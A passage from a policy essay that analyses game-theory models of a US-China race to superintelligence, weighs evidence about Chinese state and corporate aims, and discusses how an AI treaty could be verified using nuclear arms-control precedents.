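Their printed table gives these payoffs only if the first number in each cell belongs to the player whose choices run across the top. The first number normally belongs to the player on the left. Under that convention, a lone cooperator gets 2 and a lone defector gets 0, so cooperation is always best and there is no dilemma. The payoffs above are the ones that fit their argument.

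Let p be the chance that the rival cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 10p on average, and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Cooperating is better when 10p is greater than p + 1, so the chance that the rival cooperates needs to be only more than one-ninth, or about 11 percent.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. Suppose American officials think there is only an 8 percent chance that China is keeping an agreement, and their spies would discover a secret project half the time. If the spies find nothing, the officials should raise their estimate to about 15 percent. On these payoffs, that is enough for them to switch from racing to holding back.

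But the 11 percent figure comes almost entirely from setting the payoff for mutual cooperation at 10. If that payoff were 3, a government would have to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would cooperate, and if it were 2.1, more than 91 percent. Katzke and Futerman chose 10 to express how dangerous they think a race would be, rather than estimating it. As in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the order of the payoffs can show whether a game is a trust dilemma, but not whether cooperation requires 11 percent confidence or 91 percent.

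### When a state should pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates payoffs from assumptions about superintelligence instead of choosing the payoffs directly. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose whether to race or pause, and the result depends on five quantities.

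- C is how bad losing control would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- W is the winner's advantage. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- s is a state's safety level. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.
- Δ (delta) is the leader's lead, which is 0 when the two are level.
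- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

A state's average payoff is its chance of winning times [s − (1 − s)C], plus its chance of losing times [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C], where r is the rival's safety level. When the states are level and make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−B)), where B is (1 − s)/σ. Here e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and the racer wins about 82 percent of the time.

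Suppose that the states are level, W is 1 and the rival pauses. A state that also pauses gets 0.5, because it has an even chance of a safe win and gets nothing if it loses. A state that races gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two are equal when C is about 1.6. In general, the threshold for level states is:

C = W(1 − e^(−B)) / 2(1 − s) − 1

With these numbers, that is 0.777/0.3 − 1, or 1.59. A state that thinks catastrophe is less bad than this should race.

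If the rival races, a state that pauses has an 18 percent chance of a safe win, but the rival wins the rest of the time and brings its 15 percent risk with it. Pausing is therefore worth 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C. Racing is worth 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C, since somebody now wins by racing whatever happens. These are equal when:

C = sW(e^B − 1) / 2(1 − s) − 1

That comes to 2.96/0.3 − 1, or about 8.9. The threshold is so much higher because pausing alone cuts a state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent but reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent.

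The next table shows how the two thresholds change if the winner gains less, or if luck matters more.

| W | σ | Chance that a lone racer wins | Race whatever the rival does if C is below | Pause whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 82 percent | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 82 percent | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 68 percent | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the thresholds, a state should do whatever its rival does, so whether it should pause depends on how sure it is that its rival will. In the first row, a state that puts C at 2 must be about 79 percent sure, but one that puts C at 5 needs to be only 20 percent sure.

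In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, σ measures how much the winner depends on luck. They describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but someone always wins in the formulas. A state that expects a breakthrough to come from an unpredictable idea has less reason to race than one that expects it to come from whoever trains the biggest model first.

### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the possibilities into four "worlds" by which outcomes are stable. An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

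| World | Stable outcome | When it arises, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | The states are level and C is below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | The states are level and C is between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | The states are level and C is above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader is far ahead and C is below about 4 |

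Subversion is the least familiar of these. Suppose the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both paused, and C is 2. The leader has almost nothing to gain by taking risks, so it pauses. The laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 5 to 19 percent and, even after allowing for the danger, its average payoff from 0.05 to 0.10.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players responded to what their opponent had just done. People playing a game in a laboratory have much less to lose than national leaders, so the experiment is weak evidence about how China's leaders would act. But it suggests that American policies to keep China behind could make Chinese developers less careful. In the example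 above, the reckless laggard usually loses, so the overall risk of catastrophe is still under 3 percent, compared with 15 percent if both states race. A large American lead could therefore make the world safer even if it made China more reckless, provided that the United States actually paused.

### What the word "pause" hides

In this model, one state still builds superintelligence when both "pause". Each gets a payoff of 0.5 because it has an even chance of being the first to build a perfectly safe one. "Pausing" therefore means developing with maximum caution rather than halting. Under a real moratorium, nobody would have superintelligence, and a government's payoff would depend on how much it valued the status quo.

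The lower threshold also depends heavily on the assumption that enough caution removes all the risk. Suppose even the most careful project had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a racing one still had 15 percent, and racing gave the same 82 percent chance of winning. The lower threshold would then rise from 1.6 to about 6, because racing would add much less to the danger. People who think nobody can control superintelligence at any speed have a good argument for halting, but a poor one for merely proceeding carefully.

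The 15 percent figure also sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. If it rises to 30 percent, the lower threshold falls to about 0.6, but the upper one rises to about 21. In the model, a more dangerous race makes it easier for two states to pause together and harder for either to pause alone. That may be partly an accident of the formula, because a developer who skipped an important test might double the risk and save only a week.

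When W is 1, a C of 1.6 means the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. An official who believes "Better dead than Red" would put C at or below zero and would always race in the cases above. Compton, who thought even Nazi slavery was better than risking the end of humanity, would probably have put C much higher than 9.

### The argument that AI is not a prisoner's dilemma

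Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer, though people often treat the fact that companies and countries are already racing as proof that it is. In the model that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) present in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms race once the market for AI is large enough, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A government that takes its own companies' speed as a sign that AGI is a good bet could therefore be making a mistake.

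*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted online in August 2026, answers the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build a bomb without using it. But with AGI, Ash writes, "Making it and “firing” it are the same action," so a country that held back could not retaliate after its rival had won. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom well above 50 percent.

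The post sets a country's payoff at 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, 1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. Catastrophe has probability p and gives everyone a payoff of −D. A country that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − p) − pD, which is below 0 when p is greater than 1/(1 + D). If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good (D = 1), restraint serves a country's interest only when the risk is above 50 percent, roughly as Ash says. That threshold falls to 10 percent if catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post treats 9 as a conservative figure, since catastrophe would probably mean extinction.

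This is consistent with the lower threshold in Roussel and colleagues. At a 15 percent risk, the post's formula requires D to be at least 5.7. Converted to the same scale, their threshold of 1.6 becomes about 4.2, which is lower because racing in their model does not guarantee victory. In both models, despite their different assumptions, a fairly modest fear of catastrophe is enough to make mutual restraint stable. The post's version also applies to a real halt, since nobody builds anything when both countries hold back.

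One reader replied that the gain from winning could be as large as the loss from catastrophe, or larger, because the winner might shape the whole future according to its own values. A leader might also hope that superintelligence would save him from ageing and death. The author doubts that government leaders think this way, though he allows that the heads of AI companies might. If they do, a company's interest in racing could be much stronger than its country's.

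A more damaging reply is that a government can agree that the contest is a trust dilemma and still be right to race. If D is 9, the contest becomes a trust dilemma once the risk passes 10 percent. But at a risk of 11 percent, a country should hold back only if it is about 90 percent sure that its rival will too. The author is right that the 10 percent threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, but the amount of trust a country needs does. At a 20 percent risk, if losing is as bad as winning is good, a country has to be 44 percent sure that its rival will hold back. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be 71 percent sure. Aschenbrenner, who thinks that losing would be terrible and that China could easily break a treaty, could accept all of the post's mathematics and still want to race.

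One government's optimism is also enough to start a race. If the United States puts the risk at 20 percent and China puts it at 2 percent, China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, and the United States will then do better to build it too. The same holds if the estimates are swapped. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, but Trump decides American policy, and he called such warnings "a hoax".

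### Which of the inputs anyone can measure

The models disagree about details but depend on much the same inputs.

| Input | Effect on the case for restraint | Whether anyone can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| How much danger haste adds | Strengthens it | Only roughly, from tests and expert opinion |
| How much worse catastrophe is than defeat | Strengthens it | No, because it is a judgement of value |
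| How much the winner gains over the loser | Weakens it | Not before somebody has won |
| How much speed corner-cutting buys | Weakens it | Partly, from developers' own schedules |
| How quickly a rival would notice cheating | Strengthens it if the answer is "quickly" | Partly, through exercises |
| What the rival believes and wants | Depends on the answer | Only indirectly |

Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent risk partly on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction. But a survey about how likely AI is to end badly does not measure how much a race would add to that risk. A researcher could put the risk at 15 percent and think careful development would reduce it only to 14. By that estimate, racing would add very little danger. Surveys could ask about the difference directly,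 though the answers would still be guesses.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the second input, the cost people attach to losing control, is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures, a poll the same year in which 43 percent of people were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause extinction, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit. This is good evidence that worry has spread but weaker evidence about C, because people can become more worried if they think a catastrophe is more likely, even if they don't think it would be any worse. Policy can also be reversed. Their list includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

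Governments have the most control over how quickly they would notice cheating. They can test this by asking their own analysts to find a large data centre that an ally has tried to hide. In the invented RAND example, accelerating alone gains 24. If AGI had a 20 percent chance of arriving in any year, and cheating took a year to detect and answer, an agreement could last only if the shared danger exceeded 4.8. If detecting and answering it took three months, a danger of 1.3 would be enough. Detecting cheating will take longer if AGI projects stop needing large data centres.

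## What China is competing for

A government that misjudges what its rival wants can start a race by mistake. If the contest is a trust dilemma and American leaders wrongly believe that China is racing to build superintelligence, they will race too, which will give Chinese leaders a good reason to do the same.

A mistake of this kind largely drove the original Manhattan Project. American and British leaders feared that Germany was close to building an atomic bomb, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that the German programme was far behind. The United States continued the project, and the Soviet Union, whose spies had reported on it, later built its own bomb.

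People arguing about whether "China" is racing often mix up three questions: what goal the Chinese state has set, what Chinese companies say they are building, and what either could do with the chips it has.

### The state's plans

The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. This goal is competitive, but it did not depend on superintelligence. The plan also targeted a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. In December 2026, China's industry ministry put the figure at over 1.2 trillion yuan, about $179 billion, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*. If both figures count the same things, China reached that target about four years early.

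Later plans give little sign of a race to superintelligence. As Transformer points out, the AI Plus plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, Beijing promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even that phrase is ambiguous, because the Chinese term for AGI also means "general-purpose AI". An official who uses it may mean a system that is useful in many industries, rather than one that outperforms people at most tasks.

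Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that Beijing mainly wanted AI to help the economy move beyond low-cost exports. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and reported that most influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials who want AI to be widely used within China in ways they can "monitor and steer".

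The industry ministry's priorities fit this account. In December, the ministry reported that more than 30 percent of large industrial firms were using AI, and said it would concentrate on developing technologies such as advanced chips and basic algorithms. But it also plans to encourage research on brain-inspired AI and on world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body, such as a robot, that can act in the physical world. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that bigger language models will lead to AGI. Research that looks like industrial policy to an American could therefore also be a different route to AGI.

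China's campaign for influence abroad does not depend on superintelligence. At Shanghai's main AI conference in July 2026, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

### Official warnings about losing control

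Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must stay controllable. In November 2026, an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further and warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

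The warning is evidence that some people close to the leadership take the danger seriously, which gives them a reason for restraint. It is also evidence that they now take the technology seriously, and Aschenbrenner expected that to set off an all-out Chinese effort.

Chinese opinion is still divided. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the scholar Jiang Yuhao responded to Washington's adoption of the term "super intelligence" by saying that a new name would not make the technology more productive. He argued that the gains so far had gone mostly to software developers and companies that run data centres.

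In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues reviewed other researchers' work on Chinese intentions and concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". They note that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". The judgement is careful, but it comes from a short passage in an article about the dangers of racing and rests largely on public evidence.

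### What Chinese companies say they are building

Several Chinese companies have much more ambitious goals than those in the state's plans. Alibaba, which runs online shops and China's largest cloud-computing business, has been the most explicit. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described three phases on the way to superintelligence, according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025). AI would first become generally intelligent, then act on its own, and finally improve itself. Alibaba (2025) also said it would invest more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already promised to spend over three years.

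Alibaba pledged the $53 billion seven months before Wu's speech, for cloud computing and AI infrastructure in general, and did not say which projects the money would support, as Fortune (2025) reported. Calling it a superintelligence project would therefore be misleading. The pledge is about $18 billion a year, whereas American companies together are spending hundreds of billions on data centres. Wu also described the goal in commercial terms. He expected AGI to free people from 80 percent of routine work and superintelligence to produce "super scientists" and "super engineers", according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*.

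A year later, Wu said Alibaba planned models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, the learned numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. Its current flagship had 2.4 trillion. He again presented this as part of the pursuit of superintelligence, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026), and set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors.

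Alibaba also claims progress on getting AI to improve itself. In a press release carried by Vietnam Investment Review, *Alibaba targets 10 trillion parameters with next-generation Qwen 4 model* (2026), the company said its flagship model had spent a month designing and running experiments on its own training, without human help. After 33 rounds, the model's score on a widely used index of AI ability had risen from 40 to 45. This is the company's own account, and the gains might soon have run out. But people who expect superintelligence think it will come from AI systems that do AI research.

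Other Chinese companies have ambitions similar to Alibaba's. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The chief executive of DeepSeek has said that he wants to build AGI. At a debate covered by IT Brief UK, a speaker quoted him complaining that "money has never been the problem" and that American bans on advanced chips are. jacquesthibs has the impression that most Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may expect very useful machines but not expect the first country to build them to dominate the world.

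Some of this talk is marketing. Alibaba's shares rose 5 percent on the day of Wu's 2026 announcement. If OpenAI's need for investors is a reason to discount Altman's predictions, the same reason applies to Wu's.

These companies also give away large models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is China's largest open-weight model, according to JawaPos' *Alibaba Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026). Anyone can download it, including the US military. A government that thought its companies were close to a decisive advantage would be foolish to allow that. But giving models away is also a sensible way for a company that is behind to win users, and the company might stop once it caught up.

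### What the chips allow

Alibaba wants to build superintelligence, but its chip supply is limited. The company says it can link its newest chip, the Zhenwu V900, into clusters of up to 500,000, but it does not expect to mass-produce the chip until early 2027. Wu admits that demand far exceeds what the company can supply.

Beijing could give a single Chinese project far more computing power by pooling the country's chips. The Korea Times reports, without citing a source, that the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 percent. Suppose those figures are right, and that five American companies split the American share equally and ten Chinese companies do the same with the Chinese share. Each American company then has 15 percent of the world's total and each Chinese company 1.5 percent. If Beijing put all the Chinese chips into one project, it would have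 as much computing power as any single American company. In practice it would have less, because the chips are of different makes and in different places, and some are in rented data centres abroad.

Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. This shows that the state isn't leading a race to superintelligence, but it doesn't rule out a race by Chinese companies. The US government hasn't pooled its country's chips either, and American companies are trying to build superintelligence without a state project. Chinese companies could do the same if they had the money and the chips.

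### What outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what it says about superintelligence in private. Foreign researchers read plans, speeches and company announcements, which are all written for an audience. They cannot see classified research and may not know how many chips Chinese companies have smuggled in.

The technology analyst Paul Triolo wrote in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that the companies building China's most advanced models were all civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. That may be true of their business, but Chinese law requires companies to help with state intelligence work, so these companies could later become part of a military project.

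Some signs suggest that the state values these companies for more than their profits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns, and the state-controlled Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in AI investment. Neither is strong evidence of a race to superintelligence. A government might keep AI leaders at home to protect ordinary trade secrets, and a bank that supports the whole AI industry will lend to robot makers as well as to AI labs.

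### How the race story spread in Washington

American fears of losing an AI race to China began with the 2017 plan, according to a Transformer article that draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many officials also came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good.

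Many of the people who spread the story stood to gain from it. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Alexandr Wang's Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract while he was warning Congress about Chinese spending. In 2024 a campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the story "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government support.

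At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said that America had to beat China, while Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). People have also used the need to beat China to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips so that America can win, and Nvidia wants to sell chips to China for the same stated reason. Since the same claim is used to justify both policies, the people making it may not have studied China very closely.

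Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Garrison Lovely similarly criticizes the congressional commission that proposed an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024, calling its evidence "threadbare" in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.

An interested party's claim needs checking, but it can still be right. In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that told Trump "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter about China's growing abilities. He wanted government business, but DeepSeek had released its impressive R1 model the day before, which supported his point about those abilities. Outsiders can check claims about Chinese abilities by testing the models. Claims about Chinese aims are much harder to check,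 and Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project is the clearest example of one that turned out to be wrong.

The three critiques of the race story are not independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write both the paper behind Transformer's article and the essay in The Wire China, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. Transformer also discloses that its main funder paid for some of the research groups that it says shaped the Biden administration's approach, though this gives the magazine no obvious reason to attack the race story.

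Even people with nothing to sell can misread the evidence. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that Americans often misread China's "ambitions as achievements", its resources as useful capabilities, and single examples as representative of the whole country. They could make the first and last of these mistakes about Alibaba's plans, since a planned model with 10 trillion parameters is not yet an achievement and one company's goal isn't necessarily Beijing's.

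### Unwilling or unable

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make little sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less money than their American rivals. Kyle Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that these constraints and Beijing's policies have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways, such as making models cheaper to run.

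Supporters of export controls can take China's modest behaviour as good news, because it may mean that China would race if it could. In that case, the controls are preventing a race, and lifting them might start one. But the same behaviour would also make sense if China could race harder but does not want to. The controls would then be costing American companies sales, and they may persuade Beijing that it has to race harder.

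The controls have clearly affected what Chinese companies do. Alibaba and Huawei are developing their own chips more urgently because they cannot rely on buying Nvidia's. But Beijing wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, and a country can want them for reasons other than AI, such as supplying its phones and factories. It is harder to show that American policy has changed Chinese aims for superintelligence. Wu announced his three phases two months after the Trump administration published its plan for winning the AI race, but he may have been copying American chief executives, who were already promising superintelligence to investors.

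American statements have at least made it harder for people in China to argue for caution. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one meeting said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one anecdote, but it describes how a mistaken belief that China is racing could come true, since Chinese officials who want to race can cite American statements, just as American companies cite Chinese ones.

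### Observations that would settle the matter

In the late 1950s, US Air Force officers who wanted more missiles warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and few people could check their claim. By 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles.

Some actions would be expensive enough to reveal a lot about how a government intends to use a data centre, even though no photograph can show its intentions.

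| Observation | What it would suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing orders companies to pool their best chips for one training project | The state is racing | It might only want to use scarce chips efficiently |
| Beijing stops companies from releasing their best models openly | It thinks a lead is worth protecting | It might be trying to prevent misuse |
| Companies get many more chips and use most of them to serve customers | Adoption is the real goal | They could switch the chips to training later |
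| Beijing accepts inspectors in its largest data centres | It does not expect to gain from racing | A secret project might need less computing power |

The first would be the strongest evidence, because pooling the chips would take them away from the factories and hospitals that AI Plus is meant to help. The second may come sooner, since MacCarthy reports that China is already moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. But closing models would prove little on its own, because it could be a safety measure, which nervous Americans could easily mistake for the start of a sprint.

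The third could help show whether Chinese companies are holding back by choice or for lack of chips. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, and Alibaba's V900 should be on sale in 2027. If Chinese companies then have far more computing power and still spend most of it on running cheap models for customers, a chip shortage will no longer explain their restraint. If they use it for enormous training runs and self-improving models, the race story will be much closer to the truth than when Altman first told it.

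## Whether cooperation on shared dangers can survive the rivalry

Suppose American and Chinese leaders both wanted to stop short of superintelligence, and each would keep a promise to stop if the other did. Each would still want to check that the other had stopped, and checking could be dangerous. An inspector who confirmed that a Chinese data centre was not training a superintelligence might also learn how Chinese engineers get so much out of so few chips, or which substation to bomb in a war.

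### The trouble with inspections

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have tried to explain why arms control is so rare when arms races are so expensive. According to Katzke and Futerman, Coe and Vaynman blame a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. If no inspection can do both, each side may prefer to keep racing.

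A government with nothing illegal to hide might still refuse inspectors because it fears they will be used for spying. United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

How much inspectors need to see depends on how much confidence each government needs. Suppose American officials think there is an even chance that China is keeping an agreement, and inspectors then find nothing wrong. If the officials need to be 60 percent sure before they hold back, the inspections need to catch only a third of violations. If they need to be 90 percent sure, the inspections have to catch about 89 percent. China might accept the first kind of inspection but refuse the second.

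Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. A missile silo poses little difficulty on either count, because it looks like nothing else and contains little besides a missile. Software that plans deliveries for a supermarket can also plan them for an army, so inspectors would have to look closely. That software may also run on the same machines as a bank's records, so a close inspection would reveal a lot.

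Governments have found ways to reduce the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers an industry with many products that have both peaceful and military uses. It lets plant owners cover sensitive displays and log off their computers before inspectors come in. A data centre operator could similarly let inspectors measure how much electricity the chips use without showing them any code. But inspectors would learn more from those measurements about the size of a training run than about its purpose.

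### Whether a superintelligence project is easier to inspect

Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both of Vaynman and Volpe's conditions, but they claim that a superintelligence project would meet them. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would depend on a superintelligence that did not yet exist.

Satellites make a project of that size hard to hide and reveal nothing that rivals could not already find out, but they cannot show what the chips are doing. A company that wants a better chatbot and a company that wants superintelligence may build the same data centre, with the same chips, and use mostly the same training methods. Alibaba, for example, plans its huge expansion of data centres both to serve cloud customers and to pursue superintelligence. To tell the two aims apart, inspectors would have to examine the training itself,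 which is where the most valuable secrets are.

The claim about the economy is true of the finished system but much less so of the project. The project's chips can also serve customers, and sales of its weaker models may pay for the next model. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the training chips away from the computers that run military AI, which they think would take relatively little effort. This would protect military secrets but not commercial ones. A superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than AI in general but harder to inspect than a missile silo.

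More efficient training would make a project harder to find, as Katzke and Futerman concede. Suppose a treaty bans any training run that needs 100,000 of today's chips for three months, and better algorithms cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds each year. After three years, a cheater would need only about 3,700 chips. Inspectors would have to watch hundreds of ordinary sites instead of a few giant ones, and many of those sites would belong to firms with no interest in superintelligence. The project would then fail both conditions.

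Spreading the work across many sites could have that effect much sooner. If a developer divided the 100,000 chips among 50 sites, each would have 2,000 and look like a normal business. The sites would have to exchange a lot of data, which might reveal them, but developers could learn to do the work with less.

The two governments could count chips instead of buildings, but the smuggling of chips into China shows that Washington has not managed to track even the ones American companies designed.

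Katzke and Futerman also recommend whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips, so that one method might catch what another missed. Three independent methods that each caught half of all violations would together catch 87.5 percent, which is nearly enough for the cautious officials in the earlier example. But the methods may not be independent, because a small secret site could escape all three. Beijing is unlikely to welcome monitoring devices on American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip.

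Katzke and Futerman are probably right that a superintelligence project is the best part of AI to control by treaty, but their argument depends on how developers train models today. If training becomes more efficient, governments that wait for better evidence of the danger will find an agreement harder to verify.

### Nuclear locks and a shared test explosion

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on some nuclear dangers while aiming thousands of warheads at each other. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) cites the two countries' hotlines and arms control treaties as evidence that rivals can balance competition and cooperation.

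RAND compares AI safety methods with permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. American officials talked about these locks publicly in the 1960s, partly in the hope that Moscow would build its own. This required very little trust and no inspection of Soviet locks, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons to keep a rogue officer from firing a missile. But when China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that the technical details would reveal too much about the design of American weapons.

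A limit was harder to verify. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not come into force for 16 years, partly because many Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. To address these doubts, the two countries ran the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. Each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, one in Nevada and one in Soviet Kazakhstan.

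Washington's preferred method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and inspectors could work out the size of the explosion from how fast this happened. A cable that close might also have picked up signals about the bomb's design, so the two sides agreed on equipment to block them. The inspectors learned the size of the explosion, which was all they needed, and little else. The treaty came into force in December 1990.

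Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States and China could draw on this experiment and verify their commitments by tracking computing power. The analogy fails in several ways. A bomb's yield is a good measure of how much it can destroy, but the computing power behind a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect a large underground explosion, whereas a training run produces no such signal. Most AI also belongs to companies rather than to governments, which owned the bombs.

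In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) call AI disarmament "a nonstarter" because a country that gives up the most advanced AI also gives up medicines, inventions and growth, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools. This is a strong objection to a treaty covering all advanced AI, but a weaker one to a ban on superintelligence alone, at least if Tegmark is right that more limited tools can provide most of the benefits.

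### What the two governments have agreed

After the unsuccessful talks in Geneva in May 2024, official cooperation on AI advanced mainly at meetings between the two presidents. The two sides have sometimes described the results differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents | A "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents |
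| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must take part in any major military operation, and "joint guardrails" will follow | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

When Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalled the 2024 one between Joe Biden and Xi. Neither government offered a way to check it. Any real check would involve the computers that control nuclear weapons, which are among the last things either country would show the other.

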